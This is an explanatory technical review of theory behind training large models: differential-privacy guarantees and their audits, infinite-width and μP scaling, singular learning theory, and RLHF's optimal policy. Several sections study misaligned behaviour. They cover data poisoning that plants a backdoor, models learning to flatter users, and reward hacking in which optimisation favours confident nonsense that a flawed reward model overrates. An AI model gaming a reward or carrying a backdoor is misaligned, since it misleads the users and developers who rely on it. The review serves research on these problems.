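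However, the tests covered only single training steps on datasets of four and five records, with settings chosen to expose the flaw, so they don't show that any deployed model leaks badly. For a dataset of 60,000 images, where direct measurement was impractical, Wang and colleagues calculated that the provable guarantee for the three Opacus-based algorithms is still noticeably weaker than the claimed one. Recent versions of Opacus round the divisor down to a whole number. This removes the extra leak for the many pairs of neighbours that now share a divisor, but it remains for some pairs.

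VaultGemma avoids the problem by defining neighbouring datasets as identical except that one has a blank in place of a record. Both datasets then have the same size and the same divisor. An assessor therefore needs to know which definition of neighbours a reported ε uses, as well as its value.

### Auditing and its blind spots

A privacy audit tests the guarantee by measuring a lower limit on the true ε, which can be compared with the upper limit from the proof. The auditor trains many models, some with a planted record called a canary and some without, and uses an attack to guess which models were trained on it. Suppose the attack detects the canary 20% of the time with 1% false alarms, and δ is negligible. Then e^ε must be at least 20, so ε is at least about 3.0, and a claim of ε = 2 is false. In practice the auditor also has to allow for sampling error, which takes many training runs.

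*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviews DP auditing and concludes that researchers are still far from an audit of DP-SGD that takes little compute, gives an estimate close to the true leakage and works on the unmodified system. Training a large language model thousands of times to check its ε is impractical.

A low audit result is also hard to interpret. The standard proof assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step, but most attackers see only the final model, so the real leakage may be well below the proved limit. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) widened the gap between proof and audit by adding a filter to DP-SGD that regularly drops the most unusual examples, such as those with the largest gradients. They proved that the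 filter leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged, but the audited ε for canaries planted in the training data fell to about zero.

Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered algorithm leaks much less than the theorem allows or the audits can't detect what it leaks. Canaries are typically mislabelled or odd examples, which are what the filter removes, so an audit may measure how well the filter removes canaries more than how well the algorithm protects ordinary records. But the team also built canaries designed to get past the filter, and the audited ε was still lower than without filtering. An assessor can use a high audit result to refute a privacy claim but still needs the proof when the result is low.

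### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit applies to one record at a time, and it weakens rapidly when several records contain the same information. Removing k copies requires applying the definition k times, which multiplies ε by k. With VaultGemma's ε of 2, two copies of a sequence raise the permitted detection rate at 1% false alarms from 7.4% to 55%, and three copies raise it above 99%. A phone number that appears on a hundred web pages therefore has no meaningful protection. Google's sampling could put the same document into VaultGemma's training mixture up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

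Models with the same ε can also differ greatly in how much they reveal about their training data. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 models on invented author profiles, using many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate. They then asked each model what genre an author wrote in. With ε = 8, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter model named the right genre more than 80% of the time, while others revealed almost nothing, although all had learned the general task well.

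This doesn't contradict the theorem. The dataset contained four times as much text as the original, mostly through paraphrase, so a fact could appear in several records, and ε = 8 permits almost certain detection of even a single record. But it does show that when one model with ε = 8 passes a memorisation test, regulators can't assume that another with the same or a smaller ε will pass too. Hu and colleagues also followed the common practice of not counting the privacy loss from trying many settings on the private data, so the true ε of a carefully tuned model may be higher than the reported one.

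The definition covers behaviour in general, because the set S can be any set of models, including all those with a particular dangerous behaviour. Suppose that training with ε = 2 would produce a model with a particular backdoor once in a million runs. If an attacker slips one poisoned sequence into the data, the chance rises to at most about 7 in a million. This is a safety guarantee against an attacker who controls a single sequence, but it weakens quickly as the number of sequences grows. With six poisoned sequences the upper limit is 16%, and with seven there is practically no limit.

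Most dangerous behaviour doesn't depend on a handful of records. A model that learns to explain how to make a poison from thousands of chemistry pages would learn it almost as well if any one page were removed, and differential privacy permits this kind of learning. It also permits a model to learn a habit of flattering users or inventing sources, if the habit comes from a pattern spread across the training data. If the code is correct, VaultGemma's theorem is strong evidence about the leakage of single sequences, but an assessor would need other evidence for everything else the model does.

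## Infinite-width and Bayesian theories of neural networks

Many different settings of a network's weights can give the same training loss but behave differently on new inputs. Convergence theorems and differential privacy don't determine which of these settings training will produce. Two idealised theories are attempts to predict this. One lets the network's width, the number of units in each layer, grow without limit. The other replaces the training algorithm with Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights.

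### Very wide networks as linear models

When a gradient step changes the weights to reduce the error on a training example xᵢ, it also changes the network's output on every other input x. For a small step, the size of this side effect is proportional to

K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ)

where f is the network's output and the gradients are taken over the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this quantity and named it. In an ordinary network K keeps changing as the weights change, which makes training hard to analyse. They proved that in a fully connected network with a smooth activation function, K approaches a fixed limit as the layers become infinitely wide, and stays there during training. The network then behaves like a linear model, a weighted sum of fixed features in which training adjusts only the weights of the sum.

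With squared error and very small steps, a convergence proof takes one line. Let u be the list of outputs on the training examples and y the list of targets. Then

du/dt = −K(u − y)

where K is now the table of values for all pairs of training examples. If the smallest eigenvalue of this table is some μ above zero, the distance between u and y shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). Training loss therefore goes to zero, although the loss is not a convex function of the network's weights.

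Real networks have finite width. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) proved the same conclusion for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. The proof requires that no two training inputs are parallel and that the width is at least of the order of n⁶/(μ⁴δ³), where n is the number of examples and δ the chance of failure. For inputs of length 1, μ is at most 1/2, so with a thousand examples and δ = 0.05 the required width is above 10²³, ignoring an unknown constant. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (2018) extended the result to deeper networks, where the required width is still polynomial in n.

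This theorem places almost no condition on the labels, so it also covers networks that memorise random ones. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) instead assumes a margin, which measures how clearly the limiting kernel separates the classes and can distinguish true labels from random ones. Given a margin, the width needs to grow only like a power of log n, and the theorem also bounds the error on new data.

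### Why this limit learns no features

Take a network with m hidden units and the output

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣσ(wᵣ·x)

One gradient step moves each unit's weights wᵣ by an amount of order 1/√m, which changes that unit's term in the output by order 1/m. Since there are m terms, the output changes by order 1. With a million units, the output can move by about 1 while each unit's weights move by about a thousandth. After training, each unit responds to inputs almost exactly as it did when its weights were random.

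Networks in the kernel limit do not learn features. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, called this a fatal weakness of the kernel theory as a model of practice, because pretraining is useful only if the network learns features that later tasks can reuse. They demonstrated the problem with Word2Vec, an early method that represents each word as a list of numbers. The names of US cities and states started to form separate groups in a trained network of ordinary width, but their positions were essentially random in the kernel limit.

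Whether a very wide network learns features depends on how its weights and learning rates scale with width. In the example, replacing 1/√m with 1/m and multiplying the learning rate by m makes each unit's weights and the output both move by order 1. This is the simplest case of the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which Yang and Hu defined for deeper networks. They also proved that, within a broad family of such scaling rules, any rule under which training neither diverges nor stalls leads to either feature learning or a fixed kernel, never both. The standard scaling in common software leads to a fixed kernel once the learning rate is small enough to prevent divergence. On Word2Vec, the infinitely wide μP network did better than the kernel limit, and finite networks approached the μP network's performance as they got wider.

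*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes a way to recover features from the kernel limit, which may be possible because many tiny changes in individual units can still add up to a large one. But μP is the limit that developers have used in practice.

### Transferring learning rates from small models to large ones

If a network has a sensible infinite-width limit, its best learning rate should approach a fixed value as width grows. A developer could then find that rate on a small, cheap model and use it for the large one. Adam's learning rate for the hidden layers still has to shrink in inverse proportion to width, but μP includes this scaling, so the developer tunes one base value.

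*Tensor Programs V* (2022) tested this prediction. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate for a small image classifier shifted by roughly a factor of ten as its width rose from 256 to 8,192, while under μP it hardly moved. In the largest test, the team tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much computation as pretraining, and the large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a fresh run with GPT-3's original settings. That fresh run mistakenly used the wrong type of attention and lower numerical precision, so this comparison is flawed and the tests across widths are cleaner evidence.

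The same paper left open why the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the network's behaviour does, which the infinite-width limit doesn't explain. Transfer is useful only if the small model has the same best learning rate as the large one but a worse loss, since otherwise nobody would need the large model. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proved that the best rate converges to a nonzero constant as width grows. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), this was the first formal proof of transfer, and it covers only linear networks.

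Variants of μP are now common. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, list several language models whose published recipes use one, and see signs of similar methods in Llama 4 and Grok-2. But their experiments undermine the usual explanation of μP. At the start of training, a layer's weights are random relative to its inputs, so their contributions to the output largely cancel. Updates are built from the inputs, so their contributions add up. The effect of updates relative to weights therefore grows with the layer's width, and μP shrinks the updates to compensate.

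In training runs on Llama-type models, Kosson and colleagues found that the advantage soon disappeared at every width. From then on, μP's correction was wrong. Learning rates still transferred well, provided that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, took a particular form that cancels μP's scaling later in the run. In effect, μP only made wide models start more slowly, and a longer warm-up of the learning rate could largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites other research that also found the benefit mainly early in training.

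Other studies have tested how far the prediction extends. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied models that send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, and found that the best learning rate drifted slightly upward with width. The best rate also transferred across widths under a simpler scaling that has no theoretical guarantee of feature learning. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found good transfer across width for the same kind of model, but longer runs needed a lower peak rate, which the developers set with a separate cube-root rule for the length of training.

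### Singular learning theory

Unlike the infinite-width theories, which model gradient descent, singular learning theory starts from Bayesian inference. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed it for over two decades. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights near a given solution.

Near a minimum of the loss, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks. For one parameter w with loss w², these settings run from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4, and if w has no effect on the loss, λ is 0. With two parameters and loss (u + v)², λ is 1/2 rather than 1, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount does not change the loss. If the loss of a model with d parameters grows quadratically in every direction from the minimum, λ is d/2.

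Neural networks usually have a much smaller λ than that. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) gives the example of a ReLU unit that never activates. The weights that carry its output to the next layer can take any value, so they add nothing to λ. A solution with a lower λ is therefore simpler, in that it takes less precision to specify.

Bayesian inference combines a prior distribution over the weights with n training examples to produce a posterior, which gives each setting a probability proportional to its prior times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss on the examples. That factor becomes small once the loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum. A region's total probability is therefore roughly e^(−nL) at its best point, multiplied by the volume of settings within 1/n of that point, which is about n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the product is the free energy:

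F = nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest F is the most probable. If two solutions have equal loss, the simpler one is more probable. This remains true if the simpler one has a slightly higher loss, as long as n is small, because the log n term then outweighs the difference in loss. For example, when n is small, a region with a loss of 0.101 and λ = 10 is more probable than one with a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50.

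| Examples, n | F of the simple region | F of the complex region |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,215 | 10,576 |
| 527,000 | 53,359 | 53,359 |
| 1,000,000 | 101,138 | 100,691 |

The two regions are equally probable when 0.001n = 40 log n, at about 530,000 examples. Near this crossover, adding 10,000 examples (2%) is enough to move the posterior from 99% in the simple region to 99% in the complex one. Including the smaller terms that the formula omits would shift the crossover, but the change would still be sharp.

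Meanwhile the loss falls by only 1%, so someone watching the loss curve might see nothing unusual while the model replaces one way of solving the task with another. If the two solutions differ on inputs outside the training data, behaviour there could change suddenly. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this to alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. The complex region is now the behaviour the designers wanted, and the simple one is a shortcut that satisfies most of the training data. Even if the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss, training might stop at the shortcut. To apply the formula to a training run, they have to assume that the number of training steps stands in for n.

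### Measuring λ in trained networks

Mathematicians can't calculate λ exactly for a large network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) is still working out upper bounds for networks with three layers. Researchers therefore estimate it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual formula:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of sampled weights − loss of the trained weights)

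The samples come from a random walk that starts at the trained weights and drifts towards low loss, while a pull towards the starting point keeps it nearby. The constant β sets how strongly the loss affects the walk. At a tightly constrained solution, even small random moves raise the loss, so the estimate is high.

In small transformers, rises and falls in these estimates divide training into stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* applied this method in 2024 to a language model and to transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a later experiment by Carroll and colleagues, which used the same regression task and resembles the worked example. The network first approached a solution that generalised, with a low estimated λ, and then moved to one that memorised the training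 tasks, with a higher λ. More training led to worse generalisation, which the formula allows when memorising has a slightly lower loss.

The largest models measured so far are Pythia, an open language model, at 6.9 billion parameters, and a reward model with 9 billion. Both appear in the review of earlier work in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), which also found a problem with the usual estimator. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia, the estimator's random walk moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the walk was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained model. A pull toward the trained weights strong enough to prevent this left the data with almost no influence.

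Ji and colleagues built an estimator of λ that stays where the predictions hold. They compared its results with an independent account of how Pythia matches brackets, which they had worked out by disabling parts of the network and seeing what failed. At the end of training, the ranking of the 144 components by λ agreed fairly well with their ranking by how much damage their removal did, with a correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16. That comparison is a weaker test because they had not identified the relevant components for natural text, but it is closer to what a deployed model does.

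Near the trained weights, almost all of the estimate came from ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without singular learning theory. This makes a successful measurement weaker evidence for the theory, but doesn't refute it.

### The argument that alignment needs this theory

*You Are What You Eat*, by Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and their co-authors, argues that developers can't make advanced AI safe without a theory of this kind. Developers align models mostly by choosing training data, such as examples of good answers or human preferences between answers. The data shape the algorithms that form inside the network, and those algorithms determine what it does on unfamiliar inputs. But two networks can give the same outputs on every training and test example while using different algorithms. Testing therefore can't establish how a model will behave in new conditions, so developers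 need to know which algorithm a given dataset will produce.

Hoogland compares the situation to early steam engines. After a boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people, a parliamentary committee investigated, and scientists later developed thermodynamics, which explained how heat engines work. This history only partly supports the argument, because the committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, which engineers could adopt before the theory existed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that empirical methods may be enough, and the view that the theory may be too hard to develop in time.

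Their point about testing is sound even if singular learning theory turns out to be wrong. It is less clear whether this theory can fill the gap. For data from the same source as the training set, it gives a Bayesian learner's expected extra loss as about λ/n. Hoogland proposes a first-order correction for small changes in the data and hopes that a few higher-order terms will cover larger ones, but a user who searches for a jailbreak may be making a very large change.

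### A posterior is not a training run

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian posterior, but developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent or Adam. The posterior includes settings of the weights that no training run would reach. A training run follows one path from one starting point to a single setting, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that this setting need not be among the most probable under the posterior.

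Gradient descent samples weights from the Bayesian posterior in one special case, when a developer adds random Gaussian noise of the right size to each step, uses small steps and trains for long enough. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) points out that the noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of batches and has a different structure. Without noise, gradient descent can settle in a poor region and stay there, while with even a little noise and unlimited time it would eventually get out. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that the result therefore depends on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the time goes to infinity, though real training runs are short.

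The posterior also doesn't depend on the optimiser. In the lopsided two-value problem from the theory of Adam, the posterior concentrates on the mean as data accumulate, while Adam settles at a different value. At the edge of stability, the final curvature depends on the step size, which doesn't appear in the free-energy formula.

However, noisy gradient descent does seem to move towards solutions with low λ. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied what happens once the loss has reached zero. For example, the loss x⁴y² in two parameters is zero along both axes, so the gradient does not favour either. The loss rises like y² away from the x-axis, so λ is 1/2 there, and like x⁴ away from the y-axis, so λ is 1/4 there. Larsson's calculation indicates that with small steps, noise pushes a point on the x-axis towards the origin, where it crosses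 to the y-axis and stays. The general theorem gives the same drift towards lower λ for any loss that is analytic, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks lack. It also assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, and Larsson leaves the full proof of convergence open.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) go further and argue that, with reasonable settings, ordinary stochastic gradient descent settles locally into a version of the posterior modified to account for which regions the algorithm can reach. They report supporting experiments on several models and datasets. Carroll and colleagues' transformers also behaved much as a posterior would with more data, moving from low to high λ as training went on.

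Together, this evidence makes a preference for simple solutions plausible, but it doesn't justify the numbers. A developer couldn't use it to convert the figure of 530,000 examples into a training step at which a real model will change.

### A checked prediction and a guarantee

A guarantee covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tested, but it gives no support once an assumption fails. The kernel theorems are correct but rarely useful to an assessor, because their assumptions fail for deployed networks, which are far too narrow for Du and colleagues' theorem and do learn features.

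A theory's prediction can prove correct in tests even when its assumptions are false. Learning rates transferred in practice even though the conditions behind μP held only briefly. That success is good evidence that they will transfer to the next similar model, but weaker evidence for the theory. It doesn't automatically extend to a new architecture or a longer run, so developers kept having to repeat the experiment.

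Developers soon see a wrong learning rate in the loss curve, as they would a failure of Adam, and lose only some computing time. They could miss a wrong prediction that a model will keep its safe behaviour, because the sudden changes that singular learning theory describes may barely affect the loss. To earn similar trust, proponents of singular learning theory would have to forecast, before a run starts, when a particular behaviour will appear, and publish their failures as well as their successes.

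Until then, an assessor could reasonably use estimates of λ to decide when to add tests, but not to justify skipping any because the estimate is steady. An unexpected jump would be a reason to stop and test the model again, and a false alarm would only mean running some unnecessary tests.

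## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: optimising a learned reward

If training finds the exact optimum of its objective, how well the model behaves depends on how closely that objective matches what its designers wanted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant, is a good case for studying this because a short formula describes its optimum.

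### The method

Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns these choices into a score and trains the model to raise it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. The result is the reference policy, π_ref. A policy is a rule that gives every possible answer y to a prompt x a probability.
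2. Sample pairs of answers from this model and ask people to choose the better one in each pair.
3. Fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r(x, y), to these choices.
4. Train a new policy π, starting from π_ref, to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from π_ref.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. Under this model, people choose an answer that scores one point higher than the alternative 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher 88% of the time.

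Step 4 maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that π produces, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The penalty is meant to keep π near the kinds of answer that people compared, because the reward model is probably less accurate on other kinds. The learned score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

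### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we put this into the objective, it becomes

β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. So π* is the only optimum.

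The formula multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. With β = 0.1, an extra half point multiplies an answer's odds by e⁵, or about 148. An answer with zero probability under π_ref stays at zero, but language models normally assign every string of text a nonzero probability.

### What is proved about reaching the optimum

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, notes that the objective is strictly concave in the probabilities. Convergence would be easy if training could set each answer's probability directly, but training adjusts the network's weights, and the objective isn't concave in those. The usual algorithm for step 4 is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as only an approximate optimiser for this objective.

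Convergence proofs exist for idealised versions of this method. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025), which concerns planning rather than language models, proves that alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it converges to the best policy in its class if rewards and KL divergences are bounded. For language models, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves an upper bound on the size of the gradient that depends on how much the reward model's scores vary among the answers the policy currently gives. A reward model that gives those answers similar scores therefore makes training slow.

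Other theorems assume that the developer finds the optimum, and they bound the loss caused by an inaccurate reward model. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives a bound that shrinks like 1/n for n comparisons, but the bound contains the factor 128e^(4R)R², where R is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 7,000 for R = 1 and 1.6 trillion for R = 5. Many such guarantees also depend on coverage, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes, which means that the comparisons have to include the kinds of answer that the trained policy will give.

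Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the policy. When people compare two answers to the same prompt, Z cancels, so the developer can fit the policy directly to their choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each set of preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows has a policy that represents it. The theorem doesn't show that training finds that policy, or how fast. With limited data, the DPO loss may not have a minimum. If people reject an answer every time it appears, the loss keeps falling as that answer's probability goes to zero, for any β.

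### A rare answer with too high a score

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that a learned reward function might have "pathologically high values" in some direction. A small example shows how such a value affects the optimal policy.

Suppose that half of the reference model's answers to a prompt are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are useless, with a true reward of 0. About one answer in a million is confident nonsense. Its true reward is also 0, but the reward model gives it 10. All the other scores are correct. The table applies the formula for π* with different penalties:

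| β | KL from reference (nats) | Good answers | Nonsense | Average score from reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 62% | 0.01% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 72% | 1.2% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 13.7 | 0.8% | 99.1% | 9.92 |

The share of good answers is also the average true reward. As β falls, it rises from 0.50 to 0.72 and then drops sharply, while the average score keeps rising. A developer who looked only at the score would think the last policy was by far the best.

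The reward model's average error on the reference model's answers is 0.00001, and a check of 10,000 sampled answers would miss the faulty score 99% of the time. More generally, if the reference model produces nonsense with probability q, the optimal policy produces mostly nonsense once the nonsense scores higher than the other answers by somewhat more than β ln(1/q). The average error is then about q times that amount, which goes to zero as q does. So for any β and any limit on the average error, some reward model meets the limit but has an optimal policy that produces almost nothing but nonsense. Without a penalty, the nonsense only has to get the highest score.

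The penalty gives a guarantee if all scores lie in a range of width R. The optimal policy is then at most e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference model to give any particular answer, so its average error is at most e^(R/β) times the reference model's. In the example, this limits the error to 0.22 when β = 1 (the actual error is 0.12). When β = 0.5, the factor is 485 million, so the bound is useless.

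A real training run might never reach the bad optimum. If it sampled 100,000 answers to this prompt from the reference model, there would be a 90% chance that none of them was the nonsense answer, in which case training would not reinforce it. Here the user benefits from the failure to converge, and a better optimiser would make the model worse by finding the nonsense answer.

### When a proxy can be exploited

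In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a developer could optimise a proxy without risking a lower true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies where the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. If a pair is unhackable, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

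Their main theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions. If the set of policies includes all those that choose actions at random, an unhackable pair of rewards must either rank all policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same value. A useful proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

Adding randomness to one of their examples shows why it matters. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner, but the proxy reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must follow a fixed plan, this pair of rewards is unhackable. Now suppose it can also clean the bedroom and kitchen with probability 0.9 and otherwise do nothing. This policy scores 0.9 on the proxy and is worth 1.8 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy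 but is worse for the owner. Language models normally sample their answers, so they are random policies too.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, where Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers just two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy. Under the paper's assumptions, optimising the repaired proxy does not produce a policy worse than the reference policy.

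Hackability is also a weak condition. It requires only that the proxy and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, not that training would move from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it also counts cases where the proxy undervalues brilliant behaviour. The theorem rules out a kind of guarantee, but it doesn't predict that a particular model will fail.

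### Heavy-tailed errors

The damage from optimising a learned reward depends on how quickly errors in that reward become rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward, a proxy, as the true value V plus an error X. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows.

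Suppose the error in the learned reward has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability t⁻³ under the reference policy. If a new policy differs only in giving answers with an error above t a fraction 10/t of the time, its average score is higher by about 10 or more. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 0.16 nats when t = 1,000 and at most 0.0003 nats when t = 1,000,000. The new policy is then almost identical to the reference policy and no more useful, but it scores far higher. If the tail were e⁻ᵗ instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats however large t was.

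Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean and any KL penalty weight β, some policies achieve arbitrarily high penalised scores. No optimal policy therefore exists (the normalising constant Z is infinite), and a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem.

They prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true value V. As β goes to zero, the true value of the optimal policy grows without limit, provided that V has no upper limit. This happens because the factor exp((V + X)/β) in the formula for π* splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so the policy favours high V exactly as it would if the reward model had no errors. Real errors are probably not independent of V. In the example above, the reward model overrated only a useless answer, and that was enough to ruin the policy even though every score was finite.

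Errors that average zero at every level of V don't guarantee that V keeps improving either. Kwa and colleagues consider a case where V is normally distributed and the reward model makes normally distributed errors only on answers with V between −1 and 1. If we select answers with ever higher scores, nearly all of them come from that range. The paper gives the limit of their average V as 0. The correct limit is 1, but V stops improving in either case.

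To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. If a model gave the best text they found as 1% of its answers, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but a sample of 16,000 shows little about answers that occur once in a million, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

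### Measured over-optimisation

Asking people for new ratings throughout a training run is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy and scored the outputs with the large model, calling its score the "gold" reward.

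They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold reward first rose and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and with a and b fitted for each proxy, the gold reward followed

- best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

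According to the first formula, the gain in gold reward disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If the gold reward peaks at 3 nats, it returns to its starting level at 12. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

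DPO drops the reward model but still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. Correcting for answer length didn't help and may have made over-optimisation worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no policy within K nats of the reference can gain more than

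σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

More optimisation can help while K is smaller than the other term. Once K is larger, only more data can help, and it helps slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37%.

They tested this on newer models, using a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the preferences and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward over best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the results don't clearly favour either logarithmic form. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the preference labels.

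The theorem explains why the gain levels off but not why it turns into a loss. The best proxy in the theorem is the average true reward given the data, and optimising this proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from errors in trained networks that the theorem does not cover. Aouad and colleagues did not use human raters or policies trained by reinforcement learning, and they list both as future work.

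### The argument for a limit on optimisation

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, attack what they call the objective satisfaction assumption, the belief that a trained model actually satisfies its objective. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

- Approximation error: the network can't represent the ideal solution.
- Estimation error: the training data are a finite and imperfect sample of the real world.
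- Optimisation error: the algorithm stops before it reaches the best solution for the training data.

Misspecification is another source of error, because nobody can write a formula that captures everything people want. In RLHF, the reward model has this error and others, and the policy trained on it adds errors of its own.

They treat each of the three parts as zero or more, so any one of them above zero would rule out the ideal solution. But optimisation error can be negative when measured on new data, because a model that stops short of the best fit to its training data may do better on new data. This is one reason developers stop training early. Hardly anyone would dispute that real models miss the exact optimum, but it is harder to say how much this matters.

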